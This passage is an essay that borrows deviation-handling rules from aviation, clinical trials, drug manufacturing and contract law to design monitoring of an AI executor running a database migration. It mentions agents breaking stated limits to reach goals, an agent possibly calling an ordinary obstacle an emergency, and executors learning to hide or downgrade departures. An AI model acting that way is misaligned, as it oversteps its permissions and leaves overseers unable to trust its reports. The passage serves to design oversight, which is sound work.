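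The pilot must then obtain an amended clearance, according to FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015). Emergency authority thus covers the period between one approved plan and the next. FAA's *General Control* also lets controllers depart from their own procedures to assist an aircraft that has declared an emergency.

### Correcting, reporting and asking first

Most departures are less dramatic. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) publishes a European rule that the country kept after leaving the EU, CAA's *SERA.8020 Adherence to flight plan*. It gives controlled flights a different duty for each kind of departure:

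| Event | What the pilot must do |
|---|---|
| The aircraft has drifted off its track | Turn to regain the track as soon as practicable |
| Average airspeed at cruising level differs from the plan by 5%, or the pilot expects it to | Inform air traffic services |
| The estimated arrival time at the next reporting point is wrong by more than 2 minutes | Send a revised estimate |
| The pilot wants a different route, cruising level or destination | Ask first, and wait for clearance |
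| An emergency requires immediate action | Act, then report the action and the use of emergency authority |

These are the UK's figures. According to EUR-Lex, the EU has since amended its provisions on departures from the flight plan. *Endringer SERA 2025*, from Norway's aviation authority, Luftfartstilsynet, lists changes that apply from 1 May 2025.

The limits on speed and time detect different deviations. In still air, an aircraft with a planned speed of 450 knots covers 300 nautical miles in 40 minutes. If it flies 5% slower, it arrives about 2 minutes 6 seconds late, and the pilot reports both the speed and the time. Over 100 miles, the same slowdown delays arrival by only 42 seconds, so the pilot reports the speed but not the time. Over 600 miles, a 3% slowdown delays arrival by about two and a half minutes, so the pilot reports the time but not the speed.

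The rule matches the response to what the controller needs, whereas a single threshold for halting would treat these events the same way. A late aircraft can continue as long as the controller has an accurate forecast, but a new route could cross another aircraft's path, so the controller has to agree to it beforehand.

The engineer could sort departures from the migration plan in the same way. If the executor is running more copying processes than the plan allows, it should reduce the number at once. If it is likely to finish more than 15 minutes late, it should send a new estimate and carry on. Before putting the backup somewhere else, it should ask and wait for an answer.

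Immediate correction is the riskiest of these duties to give an AI system. Turning an aircraft back towards its track normally does little harm, but an AI executor that tries to undo a mistaken deletion may overwrite the data needed for recovery. The plan should therefore list the mistakes that the executor may correct on its own and require it to log each correction.

### Reporting without deciding blame

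The FAA's *Air Traffic Organization (ATO) Occurrence Reporting* (2022) requires US controllers who determine that a pilot's actions affected safety to report the event and, if workload permits, notify the crew. The FAA lists this amended version of Order JO 7210.632A as active. Supervisors normally enter reports before the end of the shift, and quality assurance staff classify the events later.

An older FAA order defines a "pilot deviation" more narrowly than a departure from a clearance, as an action that violates a federal aviation regulation or the tolerances of an air defence zone. Controllers tell crews about a "possible pilot deviation" and give them a telephone number to call. A controller writing for AVweb explains that the word "possible" matters because controllers don't decide whether a pilot did something wrong.

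The reporting order puts more emphasis on why an event happened than on who was at fault. Controllers must report suspected events as well as known ones, and the FAA prefers duplicate reports to a missing one. Some reportable events may involve no mistake, such as a jet abandoning its landing within half a mile of the runway. A report should not automatically lead to corrective action, and managers are not allowed to mention the event in an employee's training records. However, failing to report an event can lead to disciplinary action.

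Pilots have some protection too. In a 2021 bulletin, the FAA tells controllers to speak to pilots in a neutral, non-leading way, and reserves enforcement for cases such as intentional deviations, recklessness and unwillingness to comply. Counselling or extra training resolves most cases, according to *From Fear of the FSDO to a Mindset of Safety*, an article from AOPA, a US pilots' association.

Separating reports from blame makes people more willing to disclose mistakes that nobody else noticed. An AI executor has no licence to lose, but it might learn to stop admitting departures if a developer penalised every run in which it admitted one during training. It would be safer to have the monitor record a "possible deviation" and a person judge it later using the trace and the plan.

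### Collision-avoidance advisories

Large airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and predicts whether any will come too close. It can issue a *traffic advisory*, which helps the crew look for the other aircraft, or a *resolution advisory*, which directs them to climb or descend at a particular rate.

US regulations once required pilots to get an amended clearance before deviating from their current one, except in an emergency. The FAA had promised not to take action against pilots who deviated to follow an advisory from TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, and its *Notification to Air Traffic Control (ATC) of Deviations From ATC Clearances* (1995) turned that promise into a rule. An airline association had argued that crews should be able to respond without first working out whether the manoeuvre required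 them to declare an emergency. One commenter objected that any departure from a clearance is an emergency. The FAA disagreed because it regarded TCAS as a supplement to normal air traffic control.

The airlines' argument seems stronger than the FAA's. The system's design assumes that pilots will begin responding within five seconds, which leaves little time to classify the situation. Worry about the consequences can also slow a crew down. In guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA warns that reluctance to leave a clearance, or fear of later scrutiny, could significantly reduce or negate the system's protection.

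Pilots and airlines objected to the duty to notify controllers "as soon as possible" because they feared it would distract crews during the manoeuvre. They suggested "practical" instead. The FAA kept "possible" but explained that the report could wait until the aircraft was safe. It insisted on prompt notice because controllers direct other traffic assuming that pilots are following their clearances.

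In 16 encounters over two years, TCAS also mistakenly advised pilots to cross through each other's altitudes although controllers had already separated the aircraft. The software had detected them climbing or descending towards each other but had no information that they would level off 1,000 feet apart. The FAA required a software update to fix this. An AI monitor with access to the executor's actions but not its plan could raise the same kind of false alarm.

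The 1995 amendment added an exception for advisories to the rule against departing from a clearance, but not to the separate rule against disobeying a controller's instruction, which still mentions only emergencies. The duty to notify covers departures from both clearances and instructions, so the FAA evidently meant the exception to apply to both rules, but a literal reader could conclude otherwise.

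### Two authorities at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people were flying at about 36,000 feet on paths that crossed near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller at the Zurich control centre was responsible for both. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

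| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS gives both crews a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS directs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

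The Tupolev's crew began to descend just as TCAS directed them to climb. A co-pilot with no official role on the flight pointed out the conflict, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second instruction seemed to confirm this.

Either authority could have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. TCAS had coordinated its advisories so that one aircraft would climb and the other descend. The controller expected the Boeing to stay level, which would have left it about 1,100 feet above the Tupolev when their paths crossed. Instead, the crews followed different authorities, and both aircraft descended.

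No clear international rule established whether a controller's instruction or a collision-avoidance advisory took priority. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, warned in one technical annex against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but its operating procedures preserved the pilot's "best judgement and full authority". The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to an advisory, but it also described obeying controllers as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision and called the response to a "climb" advisory a recommendation. The BFU listed these incomplete and partly contradictory texts among the systemic causes.

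There were other causes too. The controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and he noticed the conflict too late. Maintenance had disabled a visual warning and the main telephone lines, and controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger couldn't get through.

Reporting promptly couldn't resolve the conflict either. Under ICAO procedures, controllers were not to redirect an aircraft once its pilot had reported following an advisory. The Boeing's crew reported 23 seconds after the advisory, when the radio frequency became free, but the controller was dealing with another aircraft.

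In *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, Albright (2012) writes that US rules already gave the advisory priority. Albright also describes a similar near-collision over Japan in January 2001 between two aircraft carrying 677 people. In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow an advisory regardless of any contrary instruction, unless doing so would be too dangerous. It later recommended developing a way to send advisories to controllers automatically. SKYbrary's *SE165* describes a later US safety measure that reinforced the priority of advisories.

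### An emergency clause for an AI plan

An AI executor could face the same kind of conflict. Suppose the storage system orders all programs to stop writing to a failing disk while the monitor orders the executor to reopen the old table on that disk to customers. Each order might make sense alone. The plan should state that the storage system's order takes priority, and the software should send that order to the monitor without relying on the executor to report it.

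The engineer could also permit a specific emergency departure:

> If the storage system's alarm reports that the old disk is failing, the executor may copy the customer table to the named backup location at once, even if this exceeds the time limit. It must notify the engineer immediately. It may not switch the application or delete anything until the engineer approves a new plan.

This combines features of both kinds of permitted departure. Like a collision-avoidance advisory, the alarm comes from a separate system, so the executor doesn't have to decide whether the situation is an emergency. The executor must not be able to trigger or alter the alarm. The permission covers only what the danger requires and ends with a request for a new plan, as with the pilot's emergency authority.

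Giving an AI executor the general emergency authority that pilots have would be much riskier. Pilots are relatively few, hold licences that regulators can revoke, and must answer for their decisions. They are also on board, so a bad decision can kill them. An executor has none of these reasons for restraint, and thousands of copies could share the same mistaken idea of an emergency. A demand for a written report might make a pilot more careful, but there is little reason to expect the same of an executor.

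An executor that can declare its own emergencies can bypass every other limit in the plan. The agents that Caldwell and colleagues tested often broke stated limits when they couldn't otherwise reach the goal. Under a general emergency clause, such an agent could call an ordinary obstacle an emergency. The PocketOS agent might have described its credential error that way. The plan should therefore state that being unable to finish the task is never an emergency.

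Under a narrow clause, the executor will sometimes have to wait during a real emergency that nobody listed. This is usually acceptable for the migration, which can stop safely at most points.

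## Grading deviations in clinical trials and drug manufacturing

After the migration, the engineer may have a list of possible deviations and no obvious way to tell which ones matter. People who run clinical trials routinely sort such lists. A trial follows a *protocol*, a plan that sets out who may take part, what treatment they receive and what the staff measure. The *sponsor*, often a drug company, is responsible for the trial, and *investigators* run it at hospitals and clinics. An ethics committee, known in US law as an *institutional review board* (IRB), approves the protocol and oversees the protection of participants.

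### A wide definition and an important subset

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, published the international guidance *E3 Structure and Content of Clinical Study Reports* (2013). It defines a *protocol deviation* as "any change, divergence, or departure from the study design or procedures" in the protocol. This definition is broad enough to include harmless departures. An *important protocol deviation* is one that might significantly affect the completeness, accuracy or reliability of the data, or a participant's rights, safety or well-being.

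The word "might" means that a deviation can be important without proof that it caused harm. If a nurse forgets a blood test that would reveal liver damage, the deviation is important even if the participant's liver is fine. The important subset is a little like material breach in contract law, which also separates serious failures from the rest.

FDA's *Protocol Deviations for Clinical Investigations of Drugs, Biological Products, and Devices* (2024) adopts both definitions, which US regulations lack. It is a nonbinding draft. The Federal Register notice asked for comments by 28 February 2025, but the FDA doesn't appear to have issued a final version. The agency still marked the document as a draft in August 2026, and its *Newly Added Guidance Documents* shows no final version among the drug guidance issued in 2026 up to 20 October.

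The draft responds to inconsistent definitions and labels. *Protocol Deviations*, from the drug industry group TransCelerate, reports that sponsors, trial sites and institutional review boards used a wide range of definitions. Kaushal Shah's *Protocol Deviations*, published by ACRP, an association of clinical research professionals, adds that organisations variously labelled deviations major, minor, critical or noncritical. The FDA recommends replacing all the terms for serious deviations with "important".

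Small changes in wording still move the boundary. An industry proposal described by Informa Connect would count only effects on "key study data", not on study data in general. The proposal's supporters discussed it with the FDA, which raised no objection, but the agency's draft keeps the broader wording.

### Deciding what is important before the trial starts

The sponsor is supposed to decide in advance which kinds of deviation count as important. It starts from the trial's *critical-to-quality factors*, the conditions that must hold for the trial to protect its participants and produce reliable results. Examples include accurate eligibility checks and correct measurement of the main outcome. The protocol should then name the deviations that could damage these factors.

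The FDA lists giving a participant the wrong dose as an important deviation, because it can injure the participant and confuse the comparison between treatments. It lists a small departure from a visit window under other deviations. If the protocol calls for a visit 28 days after treatment, give or take three days, and the participant comes on day 32, the staff record a deviation but probably learn much the same from the visit as they would have a day earlier.

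The same delay could be important in another trial. If a drug can damage the liver within days, doctors might miss the chance to stop treatment if a blood test is one day late. The FDA therefore lets sponsors adapt the examples to each trial, as long as they explain substantial changes to its reviewers.

According to *Risk-proportionate clinical trial monitoring*, the monitoring plan for TORPEDO-CF, a cystic fibrosis trial, lists deviations that might occur, grades each one major or minor, and gives a reason for the grade. The grade can depend on the size of the deviation. *Efficacy and safety of endoscopic cardia constriction ligation with a single-use endoscope*, the protocol for a trial of a reflux treatment, counts a slightly late follow-up contact as minor only if it doesn't affect the collection of outcomes. The deviation is major if so many follow-ups are missed that nobody can assess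 the main outcome.

In that trial, the grade also affects the analysis. Researchers may exclude participants with major deviations from the *per-protocol analysis*, which covers people treated as planned, but must keep them in the *intention-to-treat analysis*, which covers everyone in their assigned group. Anyone who graded deviations after seeing the results could therefore influence the per-protocol result, which is a strong reason to write the grades down first.

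### Faults outside the protocol

Staff can also break general rules of good clinical practice without deviating from the protocol. The FDA's example is a missing signature on the log that shows which staff may do which tasks. Someone should fix it, but the protocol probably doesn't mention this signature, so its absence is not a protocol deviation. The FDA wants to exclude such faults because counting them would add to the events that sponsors, IRBs and the agency have to review.

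This is sensible as long as the faults are recorded somewhere else. Suppose the migration's executor leaves the database password in a file that every employee can read. The plan doesn't mention passwords, so a list of departures from it would omit a serious security fault. The company needs a second list for breaches of its general rules, and the engineer should read both. In the FDA's draft, "protocol" also covers related documents such as the monitoring plan and the statistical analysis plan. An engineer could similarly attach the company's backup policy to the migration plan, so that a breach of the policy would count as a departure.

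### Who reports to whom

US rules separate planned departures from emergencies. In the table, "must" marks a legal requirement and "should" marks a recommendation in the draft:

| Event | Investigator in a drug trial | Investigator in a device trial |
|---|---|---|
| Any deviation | Should report it to the sponsor | Must keep a record of it |
| Important deviation | Should also tell the IRB on identifying it | Should also tell the IRB on identifying it |
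| Planned departure for one participant | Must get the IRB's approval first, and should get the sponsor's | Must get the sponsor's approval first, plus the FDA's and IRB's if it may affect the plan's scientific soundness or participants' rights, safety or welfare |
| Emergency | May act without prior approval to remove an apparent immediate hazard to participants, and must promptly report the change to the IRB | May act to protect a participant's life or physical well-being, and must notify the sponsor and IRB as soon as possible, within five working days |

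Section 312.66 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out the legal duties for drug trials, and section 812.150 sets out most of those for device trials. Sponsors should discuss important deviations in the main text of their report to the FDA. They should also include every deviation in the accompanying data, labeled to show whether they considered it important, so the FDA can check their classification.

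The hazard exception resembles a pilot's emergency authority, but it covers only dangers to people in the trial. An investigator can't use it to avoid losing a month of data. Under the international good practice text reproduced by Boston University (2026), investigators should likewise deviate only where necessary to remove an immediate hazard to participants, and should then tell the sponsor promptly.

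A permitted emergency change still counts as a protocol deviation if it happens before the IRB approves it. This seems right, because others may need to know about a departure from the plan even when it was allowed. If an investigator stops a drug to save a participant's life, the people analysing the results still need to know that the participant didn't receive the full course.

The FDA expects planned departures to be extremely rare, because the protocol should already be flexible enough. It advises sponsors to widen time windows where possible and drop unnecessary entry criteria and activities. *Risk-proportionate clinical trial monitoring* similarly treats a frequent deviation as a possible reason to amend the protocol. If the migration executor keeps exceeding a time limit that no one can meet, the engineer should change the limit.

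### Deviations in drug manufacturing

Section 211.100 of the same Title 21 requires factory staff to follow written procedures for making each batch, document the work as they do it, and record and justify any deviation. Under section 211.192, the quality control unit must review a batch's records before the company releases the batch. Even if it has already shipped the batch, the company must thoroughly investigate any failure to meet a specification and any unexplained discrepancy, such as far fewer tablets than the ingredients should produce. The investigation must extend to other batches and products that may share the problem.

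The regulations don't prescribe grades, so companies define their own. A common scheme has three:

- **Critical**: the deviation is likely to make the product unsafe or ineffective, such as a label that gives the wrong strength.
- **Major**: it could affect the product's quality, such as drying tablets at a temperature the company has never tested.
- **Minor**: it is unlikely to affect quality, such as mixing for a minute longer than the instructions require when tests have shown that this makes no difference.

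The last example might lie within the product's approved design space, in which case it would need no new approval from the regulator. Staff would still record it as a departure from that batch's instructions.

A typical company handles a deviation in these steps:

1. The person who discovers it records what happened, when, and which batches it affected.
2. Staff stop the work if necessary and set the affected material aside.
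3. The quality unit assesses the risk and assigns a provisional grade.
4. Investigators look for the cause and check other batches.
5. The quality unit decides whether to release, rework or reject the batch.
6. The company corrects the cause and takes steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. Someone checks later that those steps worked.

Setting material aside gives the quality unit time to revise the provisional grade before a bad batch reaches patients. In the migration, the engineer can grade the run's departures during the scheduled stop before the deletion.

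The sixth and seventh steps are easy to neglect. Trials use corrective actions too. *An Audit of Protocol Deviations Submitted to an Institutional Ethics Committee* (Jalgaonkar, Bhide and colleagues, 2016) examined how investigators at a Mumbai hospital responded to 323 major deviations. In 70 cases, investigators promised to take care in future. In another 43, they described no corrective action or only a report to the sponsor. The same kinds of deviation recurred in nearly all the studies after investigators had stated a remedy.

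### How often deviations occur

The Mumbai audit covered 1,387 studies overseen between January 2011 and August 2014. Only 73 reported any deviation, and those 73 reported 447 in total. Drug companies sponsored 9% of the studies, but these accounted for 90% of the deviations. Half of the company-sponsored studies reported at least one, compared with 10 of the other 1,261 studies.

Company trials probably aren't that much worse. Jalgaonkar and colleagues suggest that sponsors' monitors found deviations that went unnoticed elsewhere. Student dissertations produced only five reports, and the ethics committee had identified four of those deviations while reading completion reports. A low count can therefore be a sign of weak monitoring. About 90% of reports didn't say when the deviation had happened, and the rest arrived a median of 94 days after it.

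The number of deviations also depends on the trial's phase. Applied Clinical Trials' *Quantifying Protocol Deviation Experience by Clinical Phase* describes 187 protocols approved between 2013 and 2018. Phase I trials, the earliest tests in people, averaged the fewest deviations, and those deviations involved about half as large a share of patients as in Phase II and Phase III trials.

### How consistently people grade them

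Jalgaonkar and colleagues graded 72% of the Mumbai deviations as major. They counted every deviation involving safety, consent or eligibility as major. They also counted procedural deviations as major if they affected participants' well-being or the integrity of the data, or delayed a follow-up visit by more than seven days. Under these criteria, 58 of the 126 visits outside their windows were major. If they had graded all late visits as minor, the major share would have been 59%. Their criteria would also have made a consent page without a participant's initials a major deviation, whereas the FDA lists that as an example of a less important one.

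All seven authors graded the deviations separately and discussed their disagreements until they agreed, but they published only the final grades. *Discrepancy review* offers some evidence from a related task, in which reviewers compared a study's registered plan with the resulting manuscript. Agreement was low on whether a discrepancy was negligible, minor or major. Some reviewers used "negligible" for missing information that others often considered a minor problem. *Discrepancy review* concluded that the process could not reliably assess the severity of discrepancies. A set of labels therefore doesn't guarantee consistent grading, though trial staff work with more detailed protocols and may agree more often.

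Poor records make the problem worse. In *Using Large Language Models for Advanced and Flexible Labelling of Protocol Deviations* (Zou, Popko and Gaudio, 2025), two senior quality experts at the drug company Roche reviewed 309 deviations from cancer trials. They decided whether each one concerned the assessment or handling of a patient's worsening disease, an easier question than how serious the deviation was. After resolving their disagreements, they labelled 44 "yes" and 60 "maybe", the label meant for records that lacked enough detail.

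Zou and colleagues then gave the records to Llama 2, a language model from 2023. With the best instructions, it found 85% of the deviations that the experts had labelled yes or maybe, but only about half of its flags were correct. Instructions with worked examples raised that share to about 74%, but the model then found only about a third of the relevant deviations. The researchers preferred to catch more deviations and let experts discard the false alarms. A newer model would probably do better, though it couldn't recover details that nobody wrote down.

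### Five departures from the migration plan

Suppose the engineer approves the six steps together with a four-hour time limit, a requirement to put the backup on separate storage, and the emergency clause about a failing disk. The engineer also names two critical-to-quality factors: the company can recover every record at any time, and the new table matches the old one. Five departures might then receive these grades:

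| Departure | Important? | Manufacturing grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executor creates the new table before the backup | No | Minor | An empty table affects neither factor |
| The work takes six minutes too long | No | Minor | The delay affects neither factor |
| The executor skips the row count, but the copy is complete | Yes | Major | Missing rows could have gone unnoticed |
| The executor puts the backup on the old table's disk | Yes | Critical | One disk failure could destroy both copies |
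| After a disk alarm, the executor makes an emergency copy and exceeds the time limit | Yes | Major, but justified | The company's ability to recover its records was in danger |

If the engineer graded the skipped row count by its result, the executor's luck would hide a fault that could lose records in the next migration. The plan permitted the emergency copy, but the engineer still needs to hear about the failing disk immediately.

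The misplaced backup is on the list of departures only because this plan requires separate storage. Under the six steps alone, it would not be a departure, so nobody would grade it. The engineer therefore has to compare the result directly with the critical factors as well as review the list.

Minor deviations can also become important if they recur. The FDA advises sponsors to check whether the number or type of lesser deviations justifies a higher grade, and to look for the root cause when similar ones keep happening. A single six-minute overrun may not matter, but an overrun in every migration could mean that the copying tool is failing and retrying.

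### The incentive to call a deviation minor

The people who grade a deviation often benefit from calling it minor, because a minor grade means less work. In a trial, it usually removes the need to report the event to the IRB immediately and keeps the event out of the main text of the study report. In a factory, it can shorten the investigation and allow the batch to be released earlier.

A low number of major deviations also makes a trial site look good. *Impact of Protocol Amendments, Personnel Experience and Social Determinants of Health* attributes the small number at one site to how well the site prioritised consent, eligibility and safety reporting. That may well be true, but a site that grades its own deviations could produce the same number by grading generously. Sponsors of device trials face a similar temptation, because they make the initial decision about whether a change qualifies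 for a "5-day notice" to the FDA instead of prior approval. To qualify, the change must not affect the validity of the data, the plan's scientific soundness or participants' rights, safety or welfare.

When a grade is in doubt, it is better to have someone with nothing to gain from it decide than to raise it automatically, because raising every doubtful grade would overload reviewers, just as nuisance alarms do. UKCRC's *Protocol Deviations*, guidance for UK trial units, recommends written procedures that specify who classifies deviations, and notes that senior staff would usually help classify major ones. The trial's statistician assesses the effect on the data.

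An AI executor should therefore report its departures but not grade them, because it could learn to prefer the label "minor" if that label let it continue without interruption. The monitor can grade them instead, using the list of important departures that the engineer approved with the plan, and treat anything that might affect a critical factor as important until the engineer reviews it. Trial sponsors may revise their lists as data accumulate, but during a migration the monitor should only be able to add entries, since removing one could excuse a departure that has already happened. After each run, the engineer could also regrade a random sample of the minor departures without seeing the monitor's grades or how the migration turned out.

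## Judging the finished work by the tests of contract law

An engineer reviewing a finished migration does much the same job as a court deciding whether a customer must pay for imperfect work. Both have to decide how much a departure from the agreed terms matters.

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a standard summary of US rules, treats a departure and its consequences separately. Under the text in Open Casebook's *Breach*, a party that delivers anything less than the performance it owes commits a breach, even if the defect is small and nobody is at fault. But only a *material* failure releases the other side from its own obligations. The other side may first suspend its performance, then end the contract if the breaching party doesn't correct, or *cure*, the failure in time. A contractor whose shortcomings are immaterial has given *substantial performance* and can collect the price,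 minus damages.

### The pipe in the walls

The best-known case on substantial performance is *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent*, which New York's highest court decided in 1921. A building company had built George Kent a country house for more than $77,000. The contract's design specification for the plumbing called for wrought-iron pipe "of Reading manufacture". The builders finished in June 1914 and Kent moved in. The following March, he learned that some of the pipe came from other factories. His architect told the company to redo the plumbing, but most of it was now inside the walls, and replacing it would have meant demolishing substantial parts of the house. The company refused and sued for the unpaid $3,483.46, about 4.5% of the cost.

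The company offered evidence that the substitute pipe matched Reading pipe in quality, appearance, market value and cost. The only difference was the maker's name, stamped on the pipe every six or seven feet, and Kent's architect had missed it when he inspected the deliveries. The trial judge excluded the evidence and directed a verdict for Kent. An appeal court ordered a new trial, and the highest court then gave the company judgment outright, by four votes to three.

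Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote for the majority. The contract didn't expressly make payment depend on the brand of pipe, so the court had to decide whether to imply such a condition. Cardozo thought people don't normally intend a contractor to lose the rest of the price over a trivial and innocent mistake. To identify such a mistake, a court has to weigh the purpose of the term, what the owner wanted, the contractor's excuse and the harshness of insisting on the exact terms. Cardozo said this didn't allow builders to install whatever they consider "just as good", and he would not accept any change that substantially frustrated the contract's purpose.

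Kent could still claim damages. These would normally equal the cost of putting the work right, but that cost was far out of proportion to the benefit, so the court used the difference the defect made to the house's value, which was "either nominal or nothing". The company had also promised to replace defective work. When Kent asked for a second hearing, the New York Court of Appeals replied in *Jacob Youngs, Incorporated v. Kent* (1921) that breaking this promise, too, led only to damages when the defect was trivial and innocent.

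Judge McLaughlin, dissenting, thought the company had been grossly negligent. When the first 1,000 feet of pipe arrived, its superintendent reminded the plumbing foreman about the Reading requirement, and they checked the delivery together. After that, the foreman ordered pipe without naming a maker, and nobody checked it. When the plumbers uncovered about 900 feet, all but 70 feet of it came from makers other than Reading. McLaughlin also argued that Kent was entitled to the pipe he had contracted for, even if he wanted it on a whim.

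The dissent is right that an owner may have reasons a contractor can't see. Suppose the migration plan names one storage service for the backup, and the executor uses another that is equally reliable. If the engineer cares only about recovering the records, the change is like the substitute pipe. But the company may have promised its customers to keep their data in a particular country, which would make the substitute unacceptable. The executor should therefore ask before making a substitution, even if a reviewer would excuse a harmless one afterwards.

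The majority's decision also depends on when Kent discovered the problem. If his architect had read the stamps on the pipe when it was delivered, the company could have exchanged it without tearing down any walls. A monitor that checks actions before they run is in the architect's position, so it can often insist on the approved item with little rework. The court's standard for a finished house is therefore a poor guide to what such a monitor should allow.

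### Five factors for a misplaced backup

Section 241 of the Restatement lists five circumstances that help a court decide whether a failure is material. Suppose the plan requires a backup on separate storage, but the executor puts it on the old table's disk. The monitor finds this at the scheduled stop before the deletion.

| Circumstance | Application to the backup |
|---|---|
| How much of the expected benefit the injured party loses | One disk failure could destroy both copies, so the company has lost most of the protection it wanted |
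| How well compensation can make up for the loss | The executor can't pay, and money wouldn't bring back customer records |
| How much the party at fault would forfeit | The executor has no fee to lose, and rejecting the backup wastes only the work of making it |
| How likely that party is to cure the failure | Very likely, because the executor can still copy the backup to separate storage |
| How far that party acted in good faith | This depends on whether the executor misunderstood the location or knew it was wrong and reported the step as complete |

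The first three circumstances favour treating the failure as material, while the fourth favours giving the executor a chance to correct it. The two-stage rule allows for both. The engineer suspends the migration, the executor moves the backup, and the deletion goes ahead only after a test restore. If the disk fails before the executor moves the backup, the executor loses the chance to cure.

The Restatement's commentary describes the five items as "circumstances, not rules" and sets no ratio of loss to price at which a failure becomes material. It adds that a failure is less likely to be material if it comes late in the work, when the contractor has more to lose. This would be a bad principle for the migration, because the last step is the most dangerous and the executor loses nothing when the engineer stops it.

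### Good faith and wilful departures

Cardozo reserved leniency for innocent mistakes and wrote that a "willful transgressor must accept the penalty". The Restatement is less absolute. In one of its examples, a builder completes a $250,000 supermarket but, angry about an unrelated dispute, refuses to build a compressor cover that another builder would supply for $300. The owner must still pay the outstanding $40,000, less damages, because the loss is too small for the builder's bad faith to make the breach material. An honest mistake can also be material if it does enough damage.

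The record of a run may contain some evidence of an AI executor's good or bad faith. It can show whether the instruction was in the material the executor was given, whether the executor retried an action after the monitor blocked it, and whether its report omitted the departure. Penalising the executor during the run would achieve little, so this evidence is more useful for predicting what it will do next. The Restatement similarly treats a party's earlier defaults as a reason to find a failure material, partly because they make a cure less likely. If an executor appears to have knowingly ignored the storage requirement, the engineer has reason to end the run even though the backup is easy to move.

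### Perfect tender and the right to cure

Sales of goods follow a stricter rule, known as *perfect tender*, set out in section 2-601 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of model rules that US states have enacted with variations. Under the New York version, *Buyer's Rights on Improper Delivery* (New York State Senate, 2014), a buyer whose goods "fail in any respect to conform to the contract" may reject them all, accept them all, or accept some commercial units and reject the rest. A more lenient rule applies to shipments under an instalment contract.

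The Restatement's commentary explains part of the difference from building contracts. A seller can usually take back rejected goods and resell them, but a builder can't remove a house from the owner's land.

Section 2-508, in New York State Senate's *Cure by Seller of Improper Tender or Delivery; Replacement*, also lets a seller whose delivery falls short before the deadline notify the buyer and make a correct delivery in the time that remains. After the deadline, the seller gets a further reasonable time only if the seller had reasonable grounds to expect the buyer to accept the original goods. Once a buyer has accepted goods, the standard is looser, and the buyer can generally revoke acceptance only if the defect substantially impairs the goods' value.

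Similarly, nothing depends on the new customer table before the migration switches to it, so the monitor can reject the table over a single altered record and let the executor copy the rows again within the time limit. After the switch, discarding the table would lose customers' new orders, so the engineer should repair the altered record instead.

### Conditions that must be met exactly

The parties to any contract can agree that near-compliance is not enough. They do this with an *express condition*, an event that must occur before one of them has to perform.

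*Oppenheimer v. Oppenheim* (1995), also in Open Casebook, shows how strict this can be. A company had moved out of the 33rd floor of a Manhattan tower with three years left on its lease. Another firm wanted to sublet the space and connect its telephones to the firm's offices on the 29th floor. The two sides agreed that there would be no sublease "unless and until" the firm received the landlord's written consent to the work by a deadline, later extended to 25 February 1987. On that day, the company's lawyer telephoned to say that the landlord had agreed. The written consent arrived 23 days late, and the firm refused to go ahead.

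A jury found that the company had substantially performed and awarded it $1.2 million. New York's highest court unanimously threw out the award, holding that substantial performance doesn't ordinarily satisfy an express condition. The company also had little claim to sympathy, because the firm wasn't keeping any benefit from it without payment, and the owner of the company's new building had promised to cover the old rent if the company couldn't find a subtenant.

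Courts don't always enforce even an express condition strictly. The Restatement changes the pipe case so that each payment depends on the builder using only Reading pipe. A court may still excuse the mistake if the builder's loss would be disproportionate and the brand was not a material part of the bargain. Courts also interpret doubtful wording as an ordinary promise rather than a condition, and a stock phrase such as "time is of the essence" doesn't necessarily turn a date into a condition.

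Some conditions serve only as evidence. In another of the Restatement's examples, an insurance policy covers a safe only if a burglar leaves visible marks of force on every door used to enter it. The burglar picks the outer lock without leaving a mark, then punches out the inner one. If the insurer required marks only to prevent fraudulent claims, other good evidence of a forced entry is enough. The migration's row count may also serve only as evidence, in this case that the copy is complete. An executor that compares every record without separately counting the rows has better evidence, but a monitor that applies the plan literally would block the switch. The plan should say whether it requires the count itself or proof that the copy is complete.

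### Judging a breach by its consequences

International sales law differs from perfect tender. Under the United Nations sales convention (1980), a buyer may end a contract for *fundamental breach*, or if the seller fails to deliver within an extra period set by the buyer. Article 25 defines a breach as fundamental if it substantially deprives the other party of what that party was entitled to expect, unless the party in breach did not foresee this result and a reasonable person in the same position would not have foreseen it either.

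The exception fairly protects a seller, but it is unsuitable for deciding when to halt a plan, because a monitor should also stop harm that the executor couldn't have foreseen, such as the unexpected customer emails.

English law reached a similar test in the Court of Appeal's *Hong Kong Fir Shipping Co Ltd v Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha Ltd* (1961, reported in 1962). The owners of a 25-year-old ship had promised charterers that it was "in every way fitted for ordinary cargo service". Its engines needed skilled care, but the engine room had too few staff and a chief engineer who drank. The ship left Liverpool in February 1957, reached Osaka about six weeks late and then needed repairs until mid-September. The charterers cancelled in June. Freight rates had fallen steeply, so they could presumably have hired another ship for less. The court held that they had no right to cancel and upheld an award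 of £184,743 to the owners.

The charterers had argued that any breach of the promise allowed them to cancel. Lord Justice Upjohn answered that a single missing nail would break the promise, and the parties can't have meant that to end the contract. Lord Justice Diplock explained that many promises can be breached in both trivial and disastrous ways. For these, a court asks whether the resulting event deprives the other party of "substantially the whole benefit" of the contract. Diplock applied the same test to events that are nobody's fault. Applying it this way also suits an approved plan, because rows that customers add after the check can make the deletion as harmful as a faulty copy would.

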